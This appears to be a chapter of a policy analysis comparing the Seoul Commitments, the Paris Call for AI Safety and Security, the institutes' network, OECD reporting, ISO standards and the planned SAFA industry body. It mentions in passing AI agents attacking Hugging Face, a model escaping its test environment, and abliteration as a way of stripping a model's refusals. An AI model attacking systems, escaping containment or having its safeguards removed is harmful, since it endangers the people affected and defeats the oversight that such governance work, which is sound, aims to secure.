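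Michelle Donelan, the British minister, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". These are different limits. To use invented numbers, suppose ministers had called a model severely risky once it raised novices' success in planning a biological attack by 10 percentage points with its safeguards switched off. Every company would then have known which models needed strong safeguards, but each would still have had to decide how far the safeguards must lower that figure before release. One might have chosen 5 points and another 2. The ministers' threshold would have given companies a common starting point, and a company that saw no severe risk until 30 points would have had to explain why.

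### What became of the shared thresholds

The British AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a Conference on Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. They invited researchers and developers, including signatories of the Seoul Commitments, to discuss how to write and apply the frameworks due by February 2025. It was a working meeting for specialists, who had no treaty or declaration to negotiate. In early 2025, the institute published the paper on emerging practices by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson. The paper describes how other companies set thresholds but does not specify where a company should set its own.

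The governments missed their deadline, the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, which ended instead with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, a Lithuanian news report, counts 61 signatories, including China. The Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain didn't sign. Vice-President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation in his Paris speech, and BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* notes that Canada split from the American delegation by signing. The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

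Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns on AI risk, said that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley", and complained that the drafters had left out safety. The signatories did list safety among their priorities, beside openness, inclusiveness, transparency and ethics, but his complaint seems fair in substance because a one-word mention falls far short of setting a threshold.

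The New Delhi summit of February 2026 didn't return to the subject. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a closing declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives. The developers' commitments concerned usage statistics and languages. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a campaigning group, titled an issue of its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"), a reference to the Indian hosts' use of "chakras" for the summit's seven themes.

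The shared thresholds never appeared. In 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* found no authoritative set of thresholds for hacking, and neither of that autumn's declarations contains thresholds for any risk.

Politics explains part of this. The American government that had signed in Seoul left office three weeks before the Paris summit, and its successor was hostile to international rules on AI. The work was also hard, because even Anthropic's long laboratory trial on known weapons had ambiguous results, and 27 governments would have had to agree on how to interpret such results. But the ministers also made failure likely by setting an aim and a date without naming anyone to do the drafting. The network of institutes that governments planned at the same summit had staff and a work programme, and it continued after the change of government in Washington.

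### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes in a network. They wanted the institutes to use compatible technical methods, share information and resources, and monitor harms and incidents, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Freshfields. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, just before the conference on safety frameworks.

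Its members have since run joint testing exercises. American, British and Singaporean specialists led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether institutes could test the same system in comparable ways. Singapore's institute then led an exercise on two openly downloadable models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers gave the models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about topics such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. They found that the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that the AI judge's reliability also varied.

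A test in English may not be enough to show that a model meets a shared threshold. If a model gives harmful answers to 4 percent of English requests and 12 percent of Telugu ones (invented figures), it meets a 5 percent limit in English, but its rate in Telugu is more than twice the limit.

An exercise in 2025 turned to AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants said that they were mainly studying how to run such tests, rather than what the models could do. This sounds modest, but small choices about method can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that an agent has a 10 percent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. If its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts is

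1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |

This agent would fall below a threshold of one half at an institute that allows six attempts and above it at one that allows seven, though neither institute would have made a mistake. A common threshold would have little meaning until the institutes agree on the number of attempts, which is the sort of question the network is well placed to settle.

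In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name reflects Washington's dislike of the word "safety", but it is also more accurate. The members can measure what a model does, but they have no authority to decide how much risk is acceptable or to order a developer to stop.

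Members also make separate agreements with each other. The Australian Government, for instance, has agreed with Canada to exchange information on evaluation methods, do joint research and support internationally recognised guidelines. It calls both countries founding members of the network, but it did not plan to open its own safety institute until the first half of 2026, so a country could evidently join before it had an institute to do the testing.

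### The leaders' call of September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of summer 2026 brought heads of government back to the subject. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch, the Finnish president's office reported in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

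According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and said that evaluators need enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

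The word "mandatory" is odd here because the leaders directed the request at companies, which can drop any test they impose on themselves. The leaders could have promised laws that require testing, but they didn't.

The leaders' proposal uses thresholds to determine when governments must meet, whereas a company framework uses them to determine what the developer must do. Governments should find this easier to agree on, since they can accept a duty to attend a meeting without knowing what they will have to do afterwards. It could also be useful. If a new model could shut down power grids, for example, governments would want to talk before its release. But someone would still have to test the model, and the country where its developer is based would have to tell the others the result.

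News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's inspectors work under agreements that bind the states they visit, whereas the proposed institution is still an ambition. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders neither created an agency nor specified any thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the first list of supporters.

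UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative. A day after its launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Such an institution could still set standards without American support, but it would have no obvious way to inspect data centres in the United States.

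Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected on different grounds, arguing that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and existing laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expects that the reckless conduct would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was more patient, saying that governments must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and bring in more countries (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*). The two approaches are compatible, since a government can prosecute a company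 under its own law while it negotiates, so Spielkamp's criticism applies mainly to leaders who only negotiate.

### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed.

The official lists of signatories disagree. Canada's list, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives in full, has six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. The latest official list, published on 10 November with the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine states and nine companies:

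- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Canadian list omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which are on the Dutch list, but includes a Japanese company, Sakana AI, that the Dutch list omits. The Dutch list is probably more accurate because it is later. However, its nine states are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so Dutch officials may have mistaken participants for signatories. This is a little less likely because Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the endorsers.

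Only five of the nine companies had signed the Seoul Commitments: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. These five are a quarter of the Seoul signatories. Neither Google, Meta nor any Chinese developer joined the nine. The newcomers include Synthesia, which makes video avatars; Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators; and Hugging Face, a site that OpenAI's agents had attacked four months earlier.

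### A common framework

Of the signatories' three main commitments, the most important for shared frameworks is to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", building on existing ones. Companies in Seoul had promised to write separate frameworks, whereas the Paris signatories are committed to a joint one, with common standards and testing methods for cyberattacks, for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control.

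The Paris signatories didn't say who would write this framework, when it would be ready, or whether it would contain limits or only methods. The ministers in Seoul had at least given themselves a deadline. The Paris signatories recognised that the institutes' network could help make results more comparable, but they did not give it that task.

They were more definite about test results, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them. If this happens, an outsider could compare two companies' tests of the same risk, including how many attempts each model had, what baseline each company used and whether the model's safeguards were on.

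Companies should keep using a common format once they adopt it, as with the shared rulebook in Illustration 1. The word "non-sensitive" is the weak point, because a developer has a motive to call an embarrassing result sensitive and nobody is responsible for checking.

### Accountability

The signatories also affirmed that everyone in the AI industry is responsible according to their role. As part of this, they committed to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognise, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. This is the strongest language in the Call, but its force depends on each country's standards, and a developer in a country with none has nothing to comply with. The American signatories face almost no such standards at the federal level, and their government isn't a party to the Call.

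Among their own promises, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Read strictly, the last condition could allow a company that does not admit outside evaluators to keep excluding them.

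Their promise on shutdown has fewer conditions. Developers commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms that can stop any model operations within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise therefore covers internal use, which the Seoul signatories had left unclear. It doesn't cover models whose weights other people have downloaded, because the developer doesn't control those. Developers only *acknowledge* the danger of abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights to remove its trained refusals.

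Governments promised less in the Call than some summaries suggest. ABC Color reported, based on the French presidency's communiqué, that policymakers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. In the Call, they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that do so. ABC Color also left out the conditions on outside evaluation.

### Early warning

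The remaining commitment is to share information, report incidents and build early warning systems. The commitment is firm, but its details are again tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI and "material precursor signals of serious harm". They will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

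The mention of precursors is useful because a model's serious attempt to escape a test environment would probably count as a precursor even if a filter stopped it.

Policymakers also commit to offering secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, so that employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is one of the few promises in the Call that an outsider could verify, by checking whether a government has such a channel. The OpenAI employees whose security concerns the company reportedly ignored before the Hugging Face attack could have used one.

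### The Seoul Commitments in the Call

The signatories list the Seoul Commitments among several efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, including the G7's Hiroshima Process and the September leaders' call, but they don't reaffirm the commitments. Signing the Call in Paris therefore doesn't commit a company to publish a safety framework, or to make amends if it broke its Seoul promises. Mistral, for example, still hadn't published a full framework in mid-2026, and it could sign the Call without doing so.

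The phrase "building on existing frameworks" could indirectly reintroduce the Seoul Commitments. If the drafters of the common framework start from the companies' documents, they will inherit thresholds with incompatible baselines and measures, and will have to choose among them. A common framework is easier to promise before they choose, because the companies whose thresholds they reject may have to change their tests or release rules.

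### The absence of the United States and China

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but neither his government nor China's signed, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Most leading developers are in those two countries, though France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere. The governments that signed therefore can't inspect most of the models they worry about unless the companies agree.

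Three large American companies made promises without their government, but they can't supply the national oversight that the Call relies on. The US government's absence also weakens the warning system. If an American company reported a dangerous incident only to the US government, that government would have no obligation under the Call to tell France or Canada.

The Trump administration doesn't reject every international agreement on AI. On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains. The declaration covers subjects including energy, logistics and the protection of sensitive technology, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Britain and Japan also signed it. The United States may have accepted this agreement because it provides access to trusted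 suppliers without limiting American developers' models.

### Whether the Call lacks teeth

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA objects that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. The text sets no penalties, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but complained that the Call provides for no regulators and nobody to follow up, and that voluntary standards hadn't worked before.

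CeSIA wants a binding international agreement instead. Its director, Charbel Segerie, helped launch a global call for "red lines", limits that no AI may cross, at the United Nations in September 2025. He said the aim was to prevent large and perhaps irreversible harms rather than punish violations afterwards (ABC Color, *Premios Nobel y científicos piden una institución internacional para poner límites*, 2025). The coalition behind the call wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, as drug companies and nuclear operators must. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support the call, according to the campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*. In its newsletter, CeSIA also argues for an agency modelled on the IAEA to verify the red lines, because it expects companies to abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles.

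Macron defended the Call as an early step. In an interview published on the day of the meeting, he said that France and its partners were creating the beginnings of frontier AI regulation, and that he would support European rules and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow (Journal du Net, *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to take the subject to the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. The French presidency also presented the Call as the first text to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That claim is generous, since sixteen companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul. The newer feature is that governments and companies signed the same text and accepted duties under it.

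CeSIA is right that the Call can't stop a developer that wants to go ahead, or one that skimps on outside testing to save time. This objection applies less to the repository and the common classification of incidents, because companies and governments gain from doing things the same way.

A harder problem for CeSIA is that a binding agreement may not have been available. The American president opposed international control, so a treaty in November 2026 would have left out the country with the most advanced developers. Fearon predicted that states in such a position would discuss monitoring or sign something vague, and the Paris Call does some of both. Macron's description will look fair if the signatories have published a standard format and filled the repository with real results by the time of the British G20 presidency. Another declaration on the same subjects would be evidence for CeSIA's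 view.

### Seoul and Paris compared

The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul Commitments on incidents and on the ability to shut a model down, but it drops the thresholds that the Seoul Commitments depend on.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own; ministers separately aimed at shared ones | None |
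| Outside evaluation | Companies list external red-teaming as a best practice, consider outside results "as appropriate" and explain whether outsiders take part | Companies support qualified evaluators where appropriate; signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a common format |
| Incident reporting | A general aim of sharing information; no duty to report an incident | A commitment to reporting and early warning; details and any new mechanism still open |
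| Shutdown | A promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds | A promise to have working shutdown mechanisms, including in training and internal use; no rule on when to use them |

The two texts differ less on outside evaluation than they appear to, because both let the company judge what is appropriate. The main advance is therefore the plan to publish results in a form that others can compare.

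The Seoul Commitments and the Paris Call complement each other on shutdown. Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, discovers during training that its model can break out of the test environment. If Larch had signed only the Seoul Commitments, it might have a threshold for stopping but no tested way to shut off a thousand running agents at once. If it had signed only the Paris Call, it would have a tested shutdown method, but its managers would have to decide under pressure whether the situation was bad enough to use it. The five companies that signed both have promised a threshold and a shutdown method, while the other four companies on the Dutch list have promised only the shutdown method.

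## A common reporting form and technical standards

The Paris Call promised a common framework for frontier models but didn't say what the companies would have in common. The companies could answer the same questions, use the same method, or have to reach the same result. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, has a competitor called Alder, and both worry about novices who want to make biological weapons.

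| What they share | Invented rule | What an outsider learns | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Describe how you test whether your model helps novices | Larch uses a written test and Alder a laboratory trial | Which model helps more |
| Method | Give the same 20 tasks to 500 novices with the model and 500 with a search engine | Larch's model adds 14 percentage points and Alder's adds 6 | Whether 14 is too much |
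| Result | Do not release a model that adds more than 10 points | Larch has to wait | How to measure the points, unless there is also a common method |

Each row takes more negotiation than the one above it because it leaves the companies less to decide for themselves. A common result also means little without a common method. If Larch and Alder agreed on the 10-point limit but wrote their own tasks, Larch could reduce its result from 14 points to 2 by choosing tasks so hard that novices failed them with or without the model.

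Most of the shared work so far concerns questions and methods. ARI (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and proposes that the federal government hold every covered developer's published framework to minimum standards. If those standards included limits on risk, they would set a common result for developers to meet.

### The Hiroshima code and the OECD form

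The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks that Japan had started that year. It is voluntary, sets no thresholds, and lists eleven actions. Many of these match the White House commitments of July 2023, such as testing models before release, reporting their limitations and protecting their weights. The code also asks developers to publish their risk management policies, help develop technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

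The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, turned the code into a reporting form, which it launched in February 2025. The form has seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure;
- what it publishes about its models;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
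- how it labels AI-generated content;
- what safety research it pays for;
- what it does for wider human interests.

Most of the form's questions are open-ended, such as how an organisation defines and classifies different types of risk, and how it tests its systems before release. The OECD publishes organisations' answers without auditing them.

Thirteen companies pledged to complete the form in the first round. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among them. The OECD published a review of twenty submissions in September 2025.

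The OECD called its findings preliminary. The organisations evaluated risk in very different ways, from attacking their own models to consulting people a system might affect. The larger technology companies generally described more elaborate methods, and mainly some of these companies used watermarks and similar technical labels. The findings are based on what the organisations said they do, and the OECD did not ask for the information it would have needed to rank them by safety.

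Suppose two companies, Larch and Alder, both report, "We red-team every major model before release." At Larch, five employees spend two weeks attacking the model, while at Alder sixty outsiders spend three months on it. Both answers are true, but a reader who compares them will conclude that the companies do the same thing.

The respondents are also different kinds of organisation. A telecommunications company that builds a customer service system on somebody else's model and a developer that trains its own both have "AI risks" to describe, but they probably mean different ones. Each report covers a whole organisation, so it may cover several models with quite different abilities.

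The OECD could improve its reporting form a great deal by asking a few narrower questions: how many people tested the model and for how many hours, how many attempts the model had at each task, whether its safeguards were on, which baseline the developer used, and how uncertain the result was. Developers presumably have these facts already. Uncertainty matters most in cases like Larch's first trial, where the gain was 14 points and the margin of error was about 16 points either way.

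Even the present form does some good, because the public can see which questions a company leaves blank. A common form also saves work, since a company can reuse one set of answers for several governments, and nobody gains by switching to a form that nobody else reads. Agreeing on a form is therefore more like choosing between two rulebooks than like a prisoners' dilemma, which is probably why the G7 could set it up within sixteen months of agreeing on the code.

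### How an international standard comes about

To share a method, companies need a written standard precise enough for an auditor to check whether they follow it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write such standards for AI through SC 42, a joint committee they created in 2017. ISO's members are national standards bodies, so each country has one vote. The experts who draft the standards come largely from companies, universities and governments.

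| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start the project | 12 weeks |
| Drafting | A working group writes the text | No fixed time; often a year or more |
| Committee draft | Members comment, sometimes in several rounds | 8 to 16 weeks a round |
| Enquiry | ISO translates the draft, then all members can vote and comment | 8 weeks, then 12 |
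| Final approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text; the committee can skip this if the previous vote required no technical changes | 8 weeks |
| Publication | Editors prepare the standard | About 6 weeks |

If the working group wrote a perfect draft overnight, the other steps would still take

12 + 8 + 8 + 12 + 8 + 6 = 54 weeks.

In practice, ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

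The voting rules also slow the process, though they give the result its legitimacy. At the enquiry stage, at least two thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must approve a draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 28 countries vote, all of them participating members, 8 can block a text that the other 20 support. Drafters therefore have a strong reason to choose wording that nobody will oppose, and a specific number such as "10 percentage points" is likely to draw objections. States and companies can also use the process for their own ends, as Chinese actors have at the ITU.

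### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The organisation must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and possible effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what it finds. An accredited body can then inspect the organisation and issue a certificate, which normally lasts three years, with annual checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certification.

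To certify Larch, an auditor checks whether it has a procedure for deciding which risks are acceptable, whether somebody is responsible for it, and whether records show that staff followed it. Like the auditor under the Joint Commitment, this auditor doesn't have to judge whether Larch's limit of 15 points is strict enough, so the certificate does not mean that a model is safe. A competitor with a limit of 40 could earn the same certificate. The certificate may cover only one product or one part of a company, so a customer should check that it covers the model they are buying.

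A standard like this is still useful. Outsiders find it hardest to tell whether a company follows its own framework, and a management system auditor sees internal records that Stelling and colleagues, for instance, could not. The standard could be combined with a decent safety framework. The auditor would check that the company follows the framework, and other people would have to debate whether the framework is sufficient.

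### Current work on frontier models

The SC 42 committee has published guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and on assessing a system's effects on people (ISO/IEC 42005), and it is working on methods for testing AI systems. These apply to AI in general, from X-ray readers to chatbots. None of the committee's published standards limits how much help a model may give a hacker or a poisoner. A developer can use them, but will have to add the parts about biological weapons and AI agents that escape control.

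The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Commission requested them in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the drafters missed. The standards have considerable legal force, but they cover high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on its code of practice.

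American work comes closest to the subject of safety frameworks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American testing institute CAISI, published a general AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It issued draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. That guidance covers many of the same topics as a company framework, including theft of weights and measuring a model's abilities before release, but it is voluntary and lets developers set the limits. NIST has also started to write "zero drafts", early texts that give standards bodies a starting point. These may well shorten the drafting stage, but voting on the standards will take as long as before.

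Formal standards now give developers a common way to organise their work and some shared vocabulary, but they don't yet provide a common test or limit for any of the severe risks in the Seoul Commitments.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, remarked sarcastically that self-regulation always goes so well.

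The Forum publishes technical reports, such as the one on risk taxonomy and thresholds that stresses marginal risk. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum can move much faster than ISO because it needs the consent of a few companies instead of dozens of countries. But it cannot compel its members to do anything, and its reports describe what companies do more than what they should do.

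### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026, three of the Forum's founders began planning a body with more ambitious tasks. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation that the brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises. According to the Cato Institute (2026), FINRA and its predecessors relied on the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel members, while the SEC reviewed the rules and kept authority over the important decisions.

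The idea spread quickly. Thomas (2026) says he proposed a federally supervised body of this kind for AI in April. Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. He wanted a board of independent technical experts, funded by industry and overseen by the government, to review models. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan.

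The White House had drafted an executive order, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. The fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on a Chinese financial news site, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

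OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

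In late September SAFA was still only a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It had no chief executive, and the companies had not contacted some of the candidates on their list. The name, the date and the list come from unnamed sources, and Stan notes that her outlet had not verified them. In its statement, OpenAI confirmed only that the work was under way.

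李 lists four proposed tasks. SAFA would:

1. support third-party testing of models before deployment;
2. write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
3. spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
4. certify independent auditors.

The third task could matter a good deal for the Seoul Commitments, which are often weak because they leave out a detail. SAFA could decide, for instance, that a developer must publish its safety report by the day of release, which would settle the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro for future models. The fourth task would help with the Joint Commitment, under which each company works with an outside auditor, because a certificate would at least stop companies from hiring auditors who know nothing about AI.

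The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, and part of the group doubted that it has the resources to keep up.

SAFA resembles FINRA less than the comparison suggests. Thomas, quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), lists FINRA's key features as mandatory membership, industry funding, and a government agency that can direct or veto its actions.

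| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Mandatory for brokerage firms that deal with the public | Rules undecided |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Force of its rules | Binding in law | None reported |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |

A broker whom FINRA expels can't keep trading with the public, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models. Without a supervisor or compulsory membership, SAFA is closer to a better-staffed Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA. One person who had worked with the Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new body mainly to respond to public concern, and that this may not solve the underlying problem.

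### Should the builders write the rules?

The case for it is mostly about knowledge and speed. Most of the people who know how to get past a model's safeguards, or how many attempts an agent needs to break into a network, work for the companies that build the models. Governments struggle to match those companies' salaries or computing power, which is partly why Hassabis proposed industry funding. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) adds that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. An April article in Lawfare also argues that AI risk is fundamentally a collective action problem, and that financial regulators have spent nearly a century refining a type of body that can deal with such problems. This argument depends on federal supervision, which SAFA would lack.

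Critics worry that technical standards would burden new developers more than established ones. Suppose a standard requires tests costing $4 million for each release. A developer with $8 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on one release, while a developer with $16 million would spend 25 percent. One reply is that a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that sells it, and that a small firm whose model can guide a novice to a biological weapon ought to test it. A well-designed standard would therefore apply only to models above a set level of capability.

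SAFA's planners seem to have something like this in mind. They did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, but SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need an evaluation, and those developers could come under the rules later. This spares them the expense of complying for now but also excludes them from the discussions. A developer of open models might find in 2028 that it must prove its safeguards hold under conditions that only a company running models on its own servers can meet. That might be the right rule, since users can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, but it would be more credible if the companies that benefit from it had not written it alone.

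Independence is harder to secure. The same companies would found the body, presumably pay for it, and be the first to face its tests. The possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Beth Barnes of METR, which already evaluates the founders' models. Both know the subject as well as anyone, but there are few experts on frontier models, and most have some tie to the companies. Hassabis' independent board would help if its members had fixed terms and the companies couldn't dismiss them, but SAFA's planners have not said how they would choose or protect its leaders.

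Bodies like FINRA also face the opposite complaint. An earlier Washington Examiner article called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state", meaning private organisations that exercise public powers without answering to voters. SAFA as planned would avoid this criticism only because it would have no public powers.

### The antitrust objection

Competitors who write rules together must also consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, almost automatically. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it.

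The objection became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), his proposal included a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The difference matters because agreeing on how to test models is different from agreeing on how fast to develop them.

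Officials were unenthusiastic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, as saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies might use safety rules to keep others out. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any developer with a concrete concern.

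Woodward also alluded to a precedent from 2014, when the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies are unlikely to violate antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures, as long as they don't share prices, output or business plans. AI developers could share ways of getting past a model's filter on similar terms. Mondaq warns that discussions of release timing, model capabilities and even technical standards come closer to violating antitrust law.

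This suggests that, across the three ways of making frameworks comparable, the legal risk grows with how much companies share. The assessments in this table are rough because courts decide such cases on their facts.

| Invented agreement between Larch and Alder | Likely antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Both answer the same published questions about their tests | Low |
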